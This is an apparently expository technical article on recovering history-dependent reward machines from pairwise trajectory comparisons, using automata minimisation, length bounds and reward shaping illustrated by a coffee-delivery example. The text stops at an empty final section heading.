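# Identifying reward models with hidden memory from trajectory comparisons

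## Rewards that depend on a hidden memory

In reinforcement learning, a reward function assigns a number to each step of an agent's behaviour, and the agent learns to maximise the total. Writing a good reward function by hand is hard, so researchers often infer one from people's judgements. They commonly show a person two trajectories, which are step-by-step records of what an agent did, and ask which is better. They usually assume that the reward for a step depends only on what happens at that step, but many ordinary tasks break this assumption. For example, an agent that walks into an office should be rewarded for delivering coffee only if it picked up the coffee earlier. The reward therefore depends on a memory of the past, which often nobody observes. This raises the question of how much of that memory can be inferred from even an unlimited number of comparisons.

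The hidden memory can be in the world or in the person giving feedback. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) describes both possibilities. The memory may be a fact about the world that the person can see but the recorded state omits, or it may be psychological, so that the person's reaction to each new event depends on what came before. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) starts from the person. Someone reading a text may swing between opposing sentiments along the way, and these internal states affect the feedback.

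### The reward machine

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, describe history-dependent rewards with a small finite machine. Its input is a stream of labels. A label is an observable event that a trajectory produces at one step, such as "coffee" or "office". The machine keeps a memory state, an unobserved variable with finitely many values that summarises the past for the purpose of reward. A reward machine then has four parts:

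- a finite set U of memory states;
- a start state u0 in U;
- an update δ, where δ(u,σ) is the memory state that follows when label σ arrives in memory state u;
- a reward r, where r(u,σ) is the number the machine pays at that step.

This is nearly the notation of *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025), which allows exactly one label per step. Toro Icarte and colleagues allow several events at once and add terminal states that end the episode. In automata theory the same object is a Mealy machine, an automaton with its outputs on the transitions, as Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023) note in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*.

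Take a trajectory with the label sequence w = σ1σ2…σT. The machine starts in u0 and moves by the rule u_t = δ(u_{t−1}, σ_t). The total reward of the sequence is

G(w) = r(u0, σ1) + r(u1, σ2) + … + r(u_{T−1}, σT).

With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the reward at step t has weight γ^(t−1). Totals below are undiscounted unless γ appears.

The update is deterministic, so the same labels always lead to the same memory state (Kausik and colleagues also allow memory that changes at random). Anyone who knew δ could compute the memory state from the labels, but the memory is hidden from an observer who sees only labels and answers, because that observer does not know δ and has to infer it along with everything else. Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, also work with an unobserved state that is a function of the history, in a wider class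 of models where the environment's behaviour depends on history too.

A machine with a single memory state has no memory, but Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that it can represent every reward that depends only on the current transition (a Markovian reward). A finite machine cannot represent a reward that depends on an unbounded count, such as how many times the agent has ever visited a place.

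### The coffee example

Toro Icarte and colleagues illustrate their machines with an office gridworld in which an agent fetches coffee and brings it to an office. In a simplified version, the labels are c (coffee), o (office) and n (neither), the memory state is "empty-handed" or "carrying", and the agent starts empty-handed.

| Memory state | Label | Reward | Next memory state |
|---|---|---|---|
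| empty-handed | c | 0 | carrying |
| empty-handed | o | 0 | empty-handed |
| empty-handed | n | 0 | empty-handed |
| carrying | c | 0 | carrying |
| carrying | o | 1 | empty-handed |
| carrying | n | 0 | carrying |

In the sequence co, the first label gives a reward of 0 and changes the memory to "carrying", and the second gives a reward of 1, so G(co) = 1. In oc, the agent reaches the office without a coffee and then picks one up but never delivers it, so G(oc) = 0. Picking up a second coffee before delivering the first adds no reward, so G(cco) = 1, but a second delivery adds 1, so G(coco) = 2.

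No reward that depends only on the current label fits these totals. Suppose such a reward assigns a to c and b to o. Then co and oc both total a + b, but their true totals differ. With a discount factor γ, the totals become a + γb and b + γa, which can differ. But the one-step sequences c and o each have a true total of 0, so a = b = 0, and co and oc would again have equal totals, both 0.

Looking at the agent's position does not help either. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) traces a walk through the gridworld that starts at cell (4,6), steps left onto the coffee machine, steps back, and goes down two cells to the office at (4,4). This walk has labels ncnno in the notation above and earns 1. An agent that skips the detour and goes straight down has labels nno and earns 0, even though its last move, from (4,5) to (4,4),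 is the same.

### From choices to differences in total reward

Early and colleagues train their models on the numerical total of each trajectory. Comparisons give less. The standard model of a comparison is the Bradley–Terry model, which Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952, according to the survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. Applied to trajectories, it makes the probability of a choice a logistic function of the difference in total reward:

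P(w preferred to w′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(G(w) − G(w′))).

We call a choice that follows this rule a logistic comparison. The difference between co, the successful delivery, and oc, the useless walk, is 1, so the rater picks co with probability 1/(1 + e^−1) = 0.731. For coco against oc the difference is 2, and the probability of picking coco is 0.881. For co against cco the difference is 0, so the rater picks each with probability 0.5.

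The step back from choices to rewards is short. Show the rater the same pair again and again, and the share of answers in favour of w approaches the true probability p. The logistic function is strictly increasing, so it has an inverse, and

G(w) − G(w′) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

For p = 0.731 the right-hand side is 1, as expected. Unlimited comparisons of a pair therefore determine the difference between its two totals. Comparisons can determine only differences, because adding the same constant to every total leaves every probability unchanged. Fang and colleagues state this for compared items in general, and it applies to trajectories if we treat each trajectory as an item and G(w) as its utility.

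The rater doesn't need to compare every pair directly. If the rater compares w1 with w2 and w2 with w3, the two differences add up to G(w1) − G(w3). The comparisons form a graph whose points are trajectories, with a line between any two that the rater compares. Within each connected piece, adding the differences along a path gives the difference between any two totals. The comparisons alone can't determine differences between pieces, because adding 5 to every total in one piece changes no choice probability. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) makes the same point about rankings, where no amount of data settles the order of two items from disconnected groups. With a fixed set of items and a connected graph, the maximum-likelihood estimate converges to the truth as the number of comparisons on every line grows, a known result that Han, Luo and Xu (2026)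 cite in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*.

Disconnected pieces arise easily in practice. A rater who only compares trajectories of equal length leaves one piece for each length. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) shows how this can leave the best behaviour undetermined. Adding a constant k to the reward at every step raises each total by k times the trajectory's length, which cancels in every equal-length comparison. If a task gives a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal, adding 2 changes that reward to +1. The best behaviour then changes from reaching the goal as quickly as possible to never reaching it, but equal-length comparisons can't detect the difference. Comparisons with the empty trajectory would remove this ambiguity, since its total is 0 by definition.

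The formula so far also assumes a known noise level. More generally, the choice probability is the logistic function of β(G(w) − G(w′)), where a larger β means fewer mistakes. The log-odds then equal β times the difference, so doubling β while halving every reward leaves all choice probabilities unchanged. If β is unknown, comparisons determine G only up to an additive constant and a positive scale factor. They still determine the ratios of reward differences. For example, the log-odds of coco over oc are twice those of co over oc for every β.

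This information about size comes from the rater's mistakes. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, observe that noisy choices of this kind reveal how far apart two totals are, while a rater who never errs reveals only their order. They add that this relies heavily on the exact shape of the noise. Real raters may not follow the logistic model. Fang and colleagues note that no set of utilities reproduces cyclic preferences of the rock-paper-scissors kind. Knox and colleagues go further and reject the assumption that people compare sums of rewards. A model based on regret (how far a trajectory falls short of optimal decisions) better predicted the preferences they collected in a grid world. The derivation above is sound for a rater who follows the logistic model, but it may not hold for others.

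### What it means to identify a machine

Identifiability concerns what unlimited data of a given kind could determine, regardless of how long a learner would need. Skalse and colleagues treat a data source as a function from reward functions to the data they would generate, and group reward functions that generate the same data. The same construction works for reward machines. Given a fixed set of trajectory pairs for the rater to compare, each machine determines a choice probability for each pair. Two machines are equivalent for these comparisons if they give the same probability for every pair, and the machines equivalent to a machine M form its equivalence class. A feature of M is identifiable if all machines in the class share it. M itself is identifiable up to a stated change, such as renaming its memory states, if every machine in the class differs from M by at most that change.

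More data cannot distinguish between machines in the same equivalence class. Murjani and Patel prove that when two candidate models give equal likelihood to everything the data can contain, the odds between them stay at the prior odds at every sample size. For comparisons, this follows because the likelihood of a record of independent answers is a product of choice probabilities, one per answer. Equivalent machines give the same probabilities, so these cancel in Bayes' rule.

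Whether a reward is identifiable depends on which differences between rewards are ignored. Knox and colleagues call a preference model identifiable if the recovered reward always has the same optimal policies as the true one. Recovering +1 per step when the true reward is −1 fails that standard, but it is a success if the reward only needs to be known up to a constant per step.

The theorems of Skalse and colleagues apply to rewards that depend only on the environment's current transition. A reward machine's rewards would take this form if we added its memory state to the environment's state, but we can do that only if we already know the memory. When the memory is unknown, the problem splits into three questions.

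By the argument above, the comparisons determine the differences in G within each connected piece. What they leave undetermined depends on which trajectories the rater compares.

G alone does not determine the machine. A machine may have spare memory states that can be merged without affecting reward, and if only the totals of finished episodes count, reward can also move from one step to another. Shehab and colleagues therefore aim for a minimal machine, one with the fewest memory states among those that fit.

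The memory states don't necessarily mean what people call them. In the coffee example, replacing "carrying" with "the rater is now expecting a delivery" changes no number in the table, although the first is a fact about the agent and the second a fact about the person. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives another example, in which strong coffee is worth 2 at the office and weak coffee is worth 1. The learner correctly recovers both payoffs, but its states are labeled only y1 and y2, and the paper's commentary interprets them as "holding the strong coffee" and "holding the weak coffee". The learned machine also wrongly moves from y1 to y2 when the agent steps on a decoration, instead of ending the episode, which under those names would mean that breaking a decoration turns strong coffee into weak coffee.

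### Why the machine matters as well as the totals

G is enough to rank a fixed list of trajectories, but an agent that has to act also needs to know the current memory state. At the office door, the agent can use that state to tell whether going in will earn a reward, without searching through the whole past. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that once the memory state is added to the environment's state, the reward is Markovian again and standard learning algorithms apply. An agent can also learn from fewer trials by using the machine to split a task into stages and to work out what an experience would have earned in a different memory state. Kausik and colleagues find that treating the entire history as the state instead turns a polynomial term in their learning guarantees into one that grows exponentially with the length of the episode.

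People also want to interpret the machine itself. Parac and colleagues value its interpretable structure, which can also help an agent transfer a policy to related tasks, and Shehab and colleagues suggest using learned machines to infer human intentions when designing incentives. These uses depend on the states and their names as well as the totals, so they require more from the data than an accurate G.

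A simpler approach is to leave the memory out of the reward model. In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025) approximate a history-dependent utility with Markovian rewards and bound how much worse the resulting policy can be. This may be good enough where history matters little, but in the coffee example, any undiscounted reward that depends only on the current label gives co and oc the same return.

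## Why memory states can be renamed and merged

A reward machine is easiest to recover when its memory updates deterministically, every sequence starts in the same memory state u0, and the rater answers logistic comparisons between label sequences of any length, including the empty one. The rater can then compare a sequence w with its own extension wσ. The two totals share every term except the last, so

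G(wσ) − G(w) = r(u, σ),

where u is the memory state after w. Skalse and colleagues define total reward for trajectory fragments of every finite length, and such a comparison needs nothing else.

In the coffee example, a rater who compares c with co picks co with probability 0.731, so o earns a step reward of 1 after c. The rater is indifferent between o and the empty sequence, so o earns 0 at the start. Comparisons like these give the reward of every label after every history, even though the memory is hidden. With a known discount factor γ, adding a label after a history w changes the total reward by γ^|w| times the label's step reward, where |w| is the length of w, so dividing by γ^|w| recovers the step reward. An unknown noise level β only rescales all step rewards by the same factor, so the comparisons still determine which step rewards are equal, which is enough to recover the memory.

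The step rewards determine every total, so the comparisons contain no further information. The remaining problem is to determine which machines produce the same outputs on every input, and automata theorists solved it in the 1950s.

### Histories with the same future

Call two histories equivalent if every continuation earns the same rewards after both. In terms of totals, w and w′ are equivalent if

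G(wz) − G(w) = G(w′z) − G(w′) for every sequence z.

The equation concerns the sum of the rewards along z. Subtracting the equation for z from the equation for zσ gives the reward for σ alone. With a discount factor, the same definition applies to the recovered step rewards.

A distinguishing continuation is one that earns different rewards after w and w′. The label o distinguishes c from the empty sequence. Nothing distinguishes c from cc or cn, since the agent holds a coffee after each, and nothing distinguishes co from the empty sequence. All histories of the coffee machine fall into two classes: those in which the last label other than n is c, and the rest. The definition uses totals but no memory states, so the comparisons determine the classes even if the observer doesn't know the machine's structure.

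The idea comes from John Myhill and Anil Nerode. Rabin and Scott (1959), in *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*, published Myhill's theorem with his permission, along with a simplified form of a theorem from Nerode's *Linear automaton transformations* (1958). In their versions, both theorems concern automata that answer yes or no after reading a sequence. Myhill's theorem treats two sequences as equivalent only if swapping one for the other never changes the answer, whatever labels come before and after them. Its proof allows up to r^r equivalence classes for an automaton with r states. Nerode's theorem considers only the labels that come after, which suits a memory because a memory matters only for what comes next. The number of classes is then the smallest number of states that any automaton with the same answers can have. Fica and Otop (2025), in *Active Automata Learning with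 Advice*, state the result in its modern form, in which the classes are the states of the minimal automaton and uniquely determine its updates.

Each class needs its own memory state. If a machine were in the same memory state after w and w′, it would give the same rewards from then on, so no continuation could distinguish the two histories. A handout from Boston University uses this argument to show that a certain automaton needs at least three states, by finding three strings that any correct automaton must send to different states.

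A finite machine therefore exists only if there are finitely many classes. If a reward grows with every visit to a place, each number of past visits forms its own class, so no finite machine can produce that reward.

### Building the minimal machine

The classes can themselves serve as memory states. Write [w] for the class of w and ε for the empty sequence, and define a machine as follows:

- the memory states are the classes;
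- the start state is [ε];
- label σ moves the machine from [w] to [wσ];
- the reward for σ in [w] is G(wσ) − G(w).

These rules are well defined because they give the same result whichever member of a class we use. If w and w′ are equivalent, then σ earns the same reward after both, by the definition with z = σ. The extended histories wσ and w′σ are also equivalent, because continuing wσ with z is the same as continuing w with σz.

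After reading any sequence w, the new machine is in state [w]. Its reward for the next label σ is G(wσ) − G(w), the same as the true machine's, so the two machines have the same totals. The new machine is minimal because it has one memory state per class, and no machine with these totals can have fewer.

It is also unique up to renaming. Suppose a machine N has the same totals and the same number of memory states, k. If a sequence w reaches a state q of N, we match q with the class [w].

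1. The match does not depend on the choice of w. If w and w′ both lead to q, then N pays the same rewards after both, so [w] = [w′].
2. Every class has a match, because every sequence leads N to some state. Since N has k states for k classes, the match is one-to-one and no state of N is left over.
3. The start state of N matches [ε], because the empty sequence leads there.
4. If w leads to q, then wσ leads to the state that follows q on σ. That state matches [wσ], so the updates agree.
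5. The reward for σ in q is G(wσ) − G(w), which is also the reward for σ in [w].

N is therefore the machine of classes with different names for its memory states.

Every step except the one-to-one part of step 2 also holds for a machine with the same totals but more than k states. Several of its states may match the same class, and it may have states that no sequence reaches. Merging the duplicates and removing the unreachable states gives the minimal machine. Unlimited comparisons of all sequences identify this minimal machine up to renaming of its states, and any other machine that fits them is the minimal one with duplicate states, unreachable states or both. The query algorithms that build these classes, including the one by Hsiung and colleagues, are designed to find the same minimal machine.

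This ambiguity does not change the agent's optimal policy. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) studies machines with random step rewards and proves that machines with the same expected rewards lead to the same optimal policy. The proof is almost immediate for a renamed machine, since only the names of its states have changed.

### Merging duplicates with Moore's method

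The construction from classes compares infinitely many histories. When the machine is already known, a much quicker method, introduced by E. F. Moore in 1956, finds which of its states to merge. Ginsburg restates this method in *On the Length of the Smallest Uniform Experiment* using a series of partitions P1, P2, P3 and so on. Two states share a class of Pk if no continuation of at most k labels distinguishes them. In Ginsburg's machines the output depends only on the state, but Ginsburg notes that most of the results also hold when the output depends on the input as well, as in a reward machine.

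For a reward machine, the partition P1 groups two states together if they give the same reward for each label. Each round then separates two states in the same class if some label takes them to different classes of the current partition. The method stops when a round separates nothing. The rule uses only the current partition, so every later round would also leave it unchanged.

We can split the "carrying" state in the coffee machine into two duplicates, A and B, that alternate whenever the agent does nothing notable. Each cell gives the reward and the next memory state.

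| Memory state | c | o | n |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty-handed | 0, carrying A | 0, empty-handed | 0, empty-handed |
| carrying A | 0, carrying A | 1, empty-handed | 0, carrying B |
| carrying B | 0, carrying B | 1, empty-handed | 0, carrying A |

The rewards for c, o and n are 0, 0, 0 in "empty-handed" and 0, 1, 0 in the two duplicate carrying states, A and B. P1 therefore has two classes, one with "empty-handed" and one with A and B. P2 separates A and B only if some label takes them to different classes of P1. Label c leaves each state in place, o takes both to "empty-handed", and n swaps them. Each label takes A and B to the same class, so P2 equals P1 and the method stops. Merging A and B gives back the original machine with two memory states.

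A search for identical rows would have missed these duplicates, because their rows differ in the columns for c and n until A and B count as the same state. Moore's method avoids this circularity by starting with as few classes as the rewards allow and separating states only when a continuation distinguishes them.

A mood that never affects reward disappears in the same way. Suppose the rater is either cheerful or gloomy, and the mood flips on every n. Together with the coffee memory, this gives four memory states. P1 groups the two empty-handed states together and the two carrying states together, because the rewards don't depend on the mood. The mood also doesn't affect whether the agent holds a coffee after the next label, so no label separates the members of a class. The method therefore stops after one round with two states, and these comparisons can't reveal whether the rater has moods.

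The result changes if a gloomy rater gives a reward of only 0.5 for a delivery. P1 then has three classes, since the two carrying states give different rewards for o. The two empty-handed states still give 0 for everything, so they start in the same class. In the next round, c takes them to different classes, so the method separates them and all four states remain. The continuation co distinguishes them because the reward for fetching a coffee and delivering it depends on the rater's mood beforehand.

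Merging also makes regularities easier to see. In the minimal coffee machine, n never changes the memory state, so deleting an idle step from a history does not affect later rewards. The same is true of the machine with duplicates, but this is harder to see from its table because n moves A to B. Fica and Otop prove a general result of this kind for yes-or-no automata. Replacing one string of labels with another, wherever it occurs, preserves all answers exactly when, from each state of the minimal automaton, both strings lead to the same state.

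### Counting the names

The start state has a fixed role, so it can keep the name u0. The other n − 1 states of a minimal machine can take the remaining names in any order, which gives (n − 1)! namings. Each naming produces a different table. If a renaming kept u0 in place and left the table unchanged, every sequence would lead to the same name before and after the renaming. Since some sequence reaches each state of a minimal machine, every state would have kept its name. The coffee machine has only one naming, the machine with moods that matter has 3! = 6, and a machine with ten memory states has 9! = 362,880.

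A computer search for a machine may visit the same solution under many of these names. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) turns the search into a satisfiability problem, in which a solver looks for true-or-false values that meet a list of constraints. Some of its constraints come from pairs of trajectories that must lead to different memory states, and another removes some solutions that differ only by a permutation. A fixed naming convention would leave only one copy of each minimal machine. For example, we could list the label sequences by length and then alphabetically, and name each memory state after the first sequence that reaches it. In the coffee machine, the names would be ε and c.

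### How long the sequences must be

So far the rater has had to compare sequences of every length. If the number of memory states has a known limit, the rater only needs to compare sequences up to a certain length.

If a machine has n states and at least two of them are distinguishable, P1 must have at least two classes. Otherwise all states would give the same rewards, and no continuation could distinguish them. Each further round adds at least one class or ends the process. There can be at most n classes, so the process is over by P(n−1). Any two distinguishable states can therefore be distinguished by a continuation of at most n − 1 labels.

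Ginsburg gives a sharper bound for machines whose states are all distinguishable. If P1 has r classes, n − r + 1 labels are enough. The rater with moods that matter has four states and r = 3, so the bound is two labels, which is the length of co.

The bound of n − 1 cannot be lowered in general. Suppose the rater gives a reward of 1 only when the agent brings a full tray of n − 1 coffees to the office, and every visit to the office empties the tray. The memory is the number of coffees on the tray, from 0 to n − 1. To distinguish an empty tray from a tray with one coffee, the agent has to fetch n − 2 more and then go to the office, which takes n − 1 labels. Going to the office earlier gives a reward of 0 and leaves the tray empty in both cases.

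The same bound applies when comparing two machines. *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (2026) calls two states equivalent, whether they belong to the same machine or to different ones, if they give the same outputs on every input sequence, or on every sequence in a chosen set. Two machines with n states each can be treated as one machine with 2n states and no transitions between the halves. If their start states are distinguishable, a continuation of at most 2n − 1 labels distinguishes them. So if the two machines give the same rewards on all sequences of up to 2n − 1 labels, they give the same rewards on all sequences.

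Rabin and Scott prove a weaker bound for two yes-or-no automata by running them together and tracking the pair of states. If the automata differ, they differ on some sequence shorter than the product of their numbers of states. For two automata with ten states each, this means checking sequences of up to 99 labels instead of 19.

The coffee machine shows that sequences of 2n − 2 labels may be too short. If the agent carries a pot that never runs out instead of a cup, it still has coffee after a delivery. The resulting pot machine also has two memory states. It gives the same rewards as the original on every sequence of one or two labels, because co is the only such sequence with a nonzero reward, and both machines give 1 for it. They differ at the third label of coo, where the original machine gives rewards 0, 1, 0 and the pot machine gives 0, 1, 1.

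An observer can also build the machine directly from sequences of this length. In a machine with n states, every reachable state is fewer than n transitions from the start, according to a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare. Histories of up to n − 1 labels therefore reach every memory state that any history reaches. One more label shows each update, and another n − 1 labels identify the state it leads to. The rater only needs to compare each sequence of up to 2n − 1 labels with the same sequence minus its last label. With three labels, two memory states require 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 pairs. Ten memory states require about 1.7 billion, so although a finite set of pairs is enough, comparing all of them is impractical for a study.

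### Why the number of states needs a limit

The MIT lecture shows why the number of states must be limited, using the example of a box with a light and two buttons, 0 and 1. Someone presses the buttons for an hour and finds that 1 turns the light on and 0 turns it off. A machine with two states fits these observations, but so does a larger one that behaves differently after four presses of 1 in a row. Without an upper bound on the number of states, the experimenter can never be sure that they have seen everything the box can do.

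The same construction works for any reward machine and any finite set of comparisons. For example, we can add a step counter to the coffee machine that stops at 1,000, and set the reward for a delivery to 2 once the counter has stopped. The new machine has about 2,000 memory states and gives the same rewards as the original on every sequence of up to 1,000 labels. Only comparisons that include longer sequences can distinguish the two machines, and a machine with a longer counter would match the original on those sequences too.

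If the observer knows that the machine has at most N memory states, sequences of up to 2N − 1 labels identify the minimal machine, even when the true number of states is much smaller than N. But if the observer assumes too few states, they can identify the wrong machine. Suppose the rater loses interest after three steps and gives zero reward from then on. On sequences of up to three labels, this rater is indistinguishable from the coffee machine, so an observer who assumed at most two memory states would stop there and wrongly accept the coffee machine.

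An observer who knows no limit on the number of states can still choose the smallest machine that fits all sequences seen so far, and repeat this with longer sequences. Let n be the number of states in the true minimal machine. Once the data include all sequences of up to 2n − 1 labels, the smallest machine that fits has at most n states, so by the length bound it agrees with the true machine on every sequence. The observer's choice is correct from then on, but the observer never learns when this happens.

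*On the Computational Complexity of Hidden Markov Model Identification* (Zubia and Jansen, 2026) describes a related problem for hidden Markov models, in which an unobserved state changes at random and produces random observations. Adding dummy states or renaming the existing ones gives a different model with the same output probabilities. A sensible definition of identifiability therefore has to restrict the models, for example by fixing the number of hidden states, and may require uniqueness only up to renaming.

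### Memory states that no sequence reaches

Suppose the coffee machine has a third memory state, "carrying a cake", in which a visit to the office earns a reward of 100. If no label leads there from "empty-handed" or "carrying", the new state has no effect on G, and changing its reward to −100 would not change any comparison. Moore's method doesn't remove such a state, because its rewards differ from those of the other states and P1 therefore puts it in a separate class. Minimising a machine therefore requires deleting the unreachable states as well as merging the equivalent ones. More states can be unreachable if the environment never produces some of the labels.

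Everything so far also assumes a known starting state. If somebody hands the agent a cake before the first step, the comparisons can't be used to predict the rater's rewards. An unknown start matters less if the machine is already known, all its states are distinguishable, and the reward at each step is visible. Ginsburg proves that a single fixed sequence of inputs is then enough to identify the state the machine ends in, wherever it began, and that a machine with n states needs at most n(n − 1)(2n − 1)/6 inputs. For the coffee machine, this bound is one input, and the label o is enough because the agent leaves the office empty-handed whether the reward is 1 or 0.

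## When only totals over whole episodes are compared

The construction from classes relies on comparing a sequence with the same sequence plus one more label, which isolates the reward for a single step. Many raters instead compare only finished episodes, such as two complete delivery rounds, so each answer depends only on the two total rewards. These totals don't determine which step earned the reward, and they can also fail to reveal part of the memory.

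Suppose an episode can stop only in certain memory states, called the ending states. Suppose also that the comparisons connect all finished episodes, and so determine G on those episodes up to one additive constant. The observer has no information about the total of an unfinished history.

### Moving reward between steps

A potential is a number φ(u) attached to each memory state u. Any potential gives a new set of rewards:

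r′(u,σ) = r(u,σ) + φ(δ(u,σ)) − φ(u).

Each step gains the potential of the memory state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves. Over an episode that passes through u0, u1, …, uT, every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the two ends remain:

G′(w) = G(w) + φ(uT) − φ(u0).

Every episode starts in u0. If φ has the same value in all ending states, every total changes by the same constant, which cancels in every comparison. If φ differs between two ending states, comparing an episode that ends in one with an episode that ends in the other reveals the change.

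In the coffee example, let φ be 0 for "empty-handed" and 0.4 for "carrying". Picking up a coffee then earns 0 + 0.4 − 0 = 0.4, and delivering it earns 1 + 0 − 0.4 = 0.6. All other rewards stay at 0. This includes taking a second cup while carrying the first, because the memory state is the same before and after that step. If every episode ends empty-handed, the totals stay the same, so comparisons can't reveal the change. For example, coco still earns 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 2. If an episode can also end while the agent is carrying a coffee, the total for oc rises from 0 to 0.4. The probability that the rater prefers co to oc then falls from 0.731 to 0.646, and enough comparisons of this pair will reveal the difference.

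The value 0.4 is arbitrary. With φ(carrying) = 1, the whole reward comes at pickup, and with φ(carrying) = 1.5, the reward is 1.5 at pickup and −0.5 at delivery. If a machine has n memory states and m of them are ending states, the observer can choose n − m numbers freely, because the ending states must share one value and only differences in φ matter.

With a discount factor γ, the change that cancels is

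r′(u,σ) = r(u,σ) + γφ(δ(u,σ)) − φ(u),

and the total of an episode with T labels becomes G(w) + γ^T φ(uT) − φ(u0). A shared value in the ending states may no longer be enough, because γ^T depends on the length of the episode. A value of 0 in every ending state always works, and Skalse and colleagues build this condition into their definition of a potential.

Discounting can also introduce penalties into the alternative rewards. For γ = 0.9 and φ(carrying) = 0.4, a pickup earns 0.36, a delivery earns 0.6, and each step on which the agent keeps holding the coffee earns −0.04. The discounted total of co is 0.36 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.9, and the total of cno is 0.36 − 0.036 + 0.486 = 0.81, as in the original machine. Someone who took the new table literally would conclude that the rater dislikes seeing the agent keep holding the coffee, but the original table contains no such penalty.

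Whether a potential is detectable also depends on whether the rater can assign reward when an episode stops. Suppose every episode ends with the label "stop", which leads from every memory state to the same final state. Episodes can then end only in that state, so φ can vary freely over all the others. In the coffee example, the rater could give 0.4 of the delivery reward early, at pickup, and subtract it if the episode stops before the delivery. The sequence oc followed by "stop" then totals 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, and the probability of preferring co returns to 0.731.

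### Which histories can share a memory state

If histories x and y lead to the same memory state, then without discounting G(xz) − G(yz) equals G(x) − G(y) for every continuation z. The observer doesn't know G(x) or G(y), but can check whether G(xz) − G(yz) stays the same as z varies. Under the resulting merging test for totals, two histories can share a memory state if the same continuations complete both and this difference is the same for all of them.

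*Pushing for Weighted Tree Automata* (Hanneforth, Maletti and Quernheim, 2018) uses the same idea for automata that multiply weights instead of adding them, so the constant difference becomes a constant factor. With discounting, G(xz)/γ^|x| − G(yz)/γ^|y| must be the same for every z. The unknown additive constant in G doesn't affect the test, with or without discounting, because it shifts the difference by the same amount for every z.

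This test still detects the coffee memory. In episodes that end with the agent empty-handed, the difference between the empty history and the history c is G(o) − G(co) = −1 for the continuation o and G(co) − G(cco) = 0 for the continuation co. Because these differences are unequal, the two histories need different memory states. The evidence for the memory is that a second cup adds nothing while the agent still holds the first.

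In other tasks the memory vanishes altogether. Suppose each episode has two labels, first a or b and then x or y, and the rater pays only at the second label, by an amount that depends on both:

- G(ax) = 1 and G(ay) = 2;
- G(bx) = 3 and G(by) = 4.

This rater has to remember the first label. An observer who could see step rewards would detect the memory at once, because x earns 1 after a and 3 after b. But in the totals, G(ax) − G(bx) = G(ay) − G(by) = −2, so a and b pass the merging test. A reward with no memory also fits all four totals: 0 for a, 2 for b, 1 for x and 2 for y. Comparing finished episodes therefore cannot distinguish a rater who remembers the first label and rewards it later from one who rewards it immediately and forgets it.

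If G(by) is instead 5, then G(ax) − G(bx) is −2 but G(ay) − G(by) is −3. Under any memoryless reward, both differences would equal the reward for a minus the reward for b, so this rater must have a memory. Totals therefore reveal a memory only when the effect of an early event depends on what happens later.

The coffee memory can vanish for the same reason if the task is more restrictive. With φ(carrying) = 1, the rater gives a reward of 1 for a pickup by an empty-handed agent and 0 for everything else. The two memory states then differ only in the reward for c. If the coffee machine stays locked until the agent has delivered its previous cup, c never occurs while the agent is carrying. A memoryless reward of 1 per pickup then gives the correct total for every episode that ends with the agent empty-handed.

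### Pushing rewards before merging

Moore's method merges memory states only if they pay the same rewards, so it would keep the states after a and b separate. *Weighted Automata in Text and Speech Processing* notes that ordinary minimisation is too weak because some states can merge only after weights have moved along the paths. *Simpler and More General Minimization for Weighted Finite-State Automata* describes Mohri's remedy, which first moves all weights into a standard position (known as pushing), then merges states in the ordinary way and removes the useless ones.

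Eisner's version of pushing, applied to rewards, uses a potential V. For each memory state u, V(u) is the total reward along the shortest continuation from u that finishes the episode, or the alphabetically first of these if there are several. In an ending state V is 0, because the empty continuation already finishes the episode. The pushed reward is r(u,σ) + V(δ(u,σ)) − V(u).

For the rater who remembers a or b, V is 1 at the start (along ax), 1 after a and 3 after b (along x in both cases).

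| Memory state | Label | Reward | Next memory state | Pushed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | a | 0 | after a | 0 |
| start | b | 0 | after b | 2 |
| after a | x | 1 | end | 0 |
| after a | y | 2 | end | 1 |
| after b | x | 3 | end | 0 |
| after b | y | 4 | end | 1 |

The pushed totals are 0, 1, 2 and 3, each 1 lower than the original, so all comparisons stay the same. The states after a and b now have identical rows, and ordinary merging combines them. The three remaining states record only how far the episode has progressed. Since no label occurs at more than one position here, a single memory state can replace all three, which gives a memoryless reward.

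If two states u and u′ pass the merging test, pushing makes their rewards equal. The same continuations finish the episode from both states, so the shortest one, which defines V, is the same for both. The two states also share a shortest continuation z after any label σ. The pushed reward for σ in u is the total along σz from u minus the total along the shortest continuation from u. Starting from u′ instead changes both totals by the same constant, so their difference stays the same. The argument also works with discounting if V is a discounted total and the pushed reward uses γV(δ(u,σ)).

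Mohri's original version uses the smallest total reward over all continuations instead of the total along the shortest one. This fails if the agent can repeat a loop with a negative total reward, because there is then no smallest total. Reward machines often contain such loops, such as when a rater penalizes every idle step. Eisner's version handles them because a shortest continuation exists whenever the episode can finish.

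For the coffee machine with episodes that end empty-handed, V(carrying) is 1, and pushing moves the entire reward to the pickup. The versions that give rewards of 0.4 and 0.6, or 1.5 and −0.5, become this same machine after pushing. The two memory states still give different rewards for c, so they do not merge.

### What remains unique

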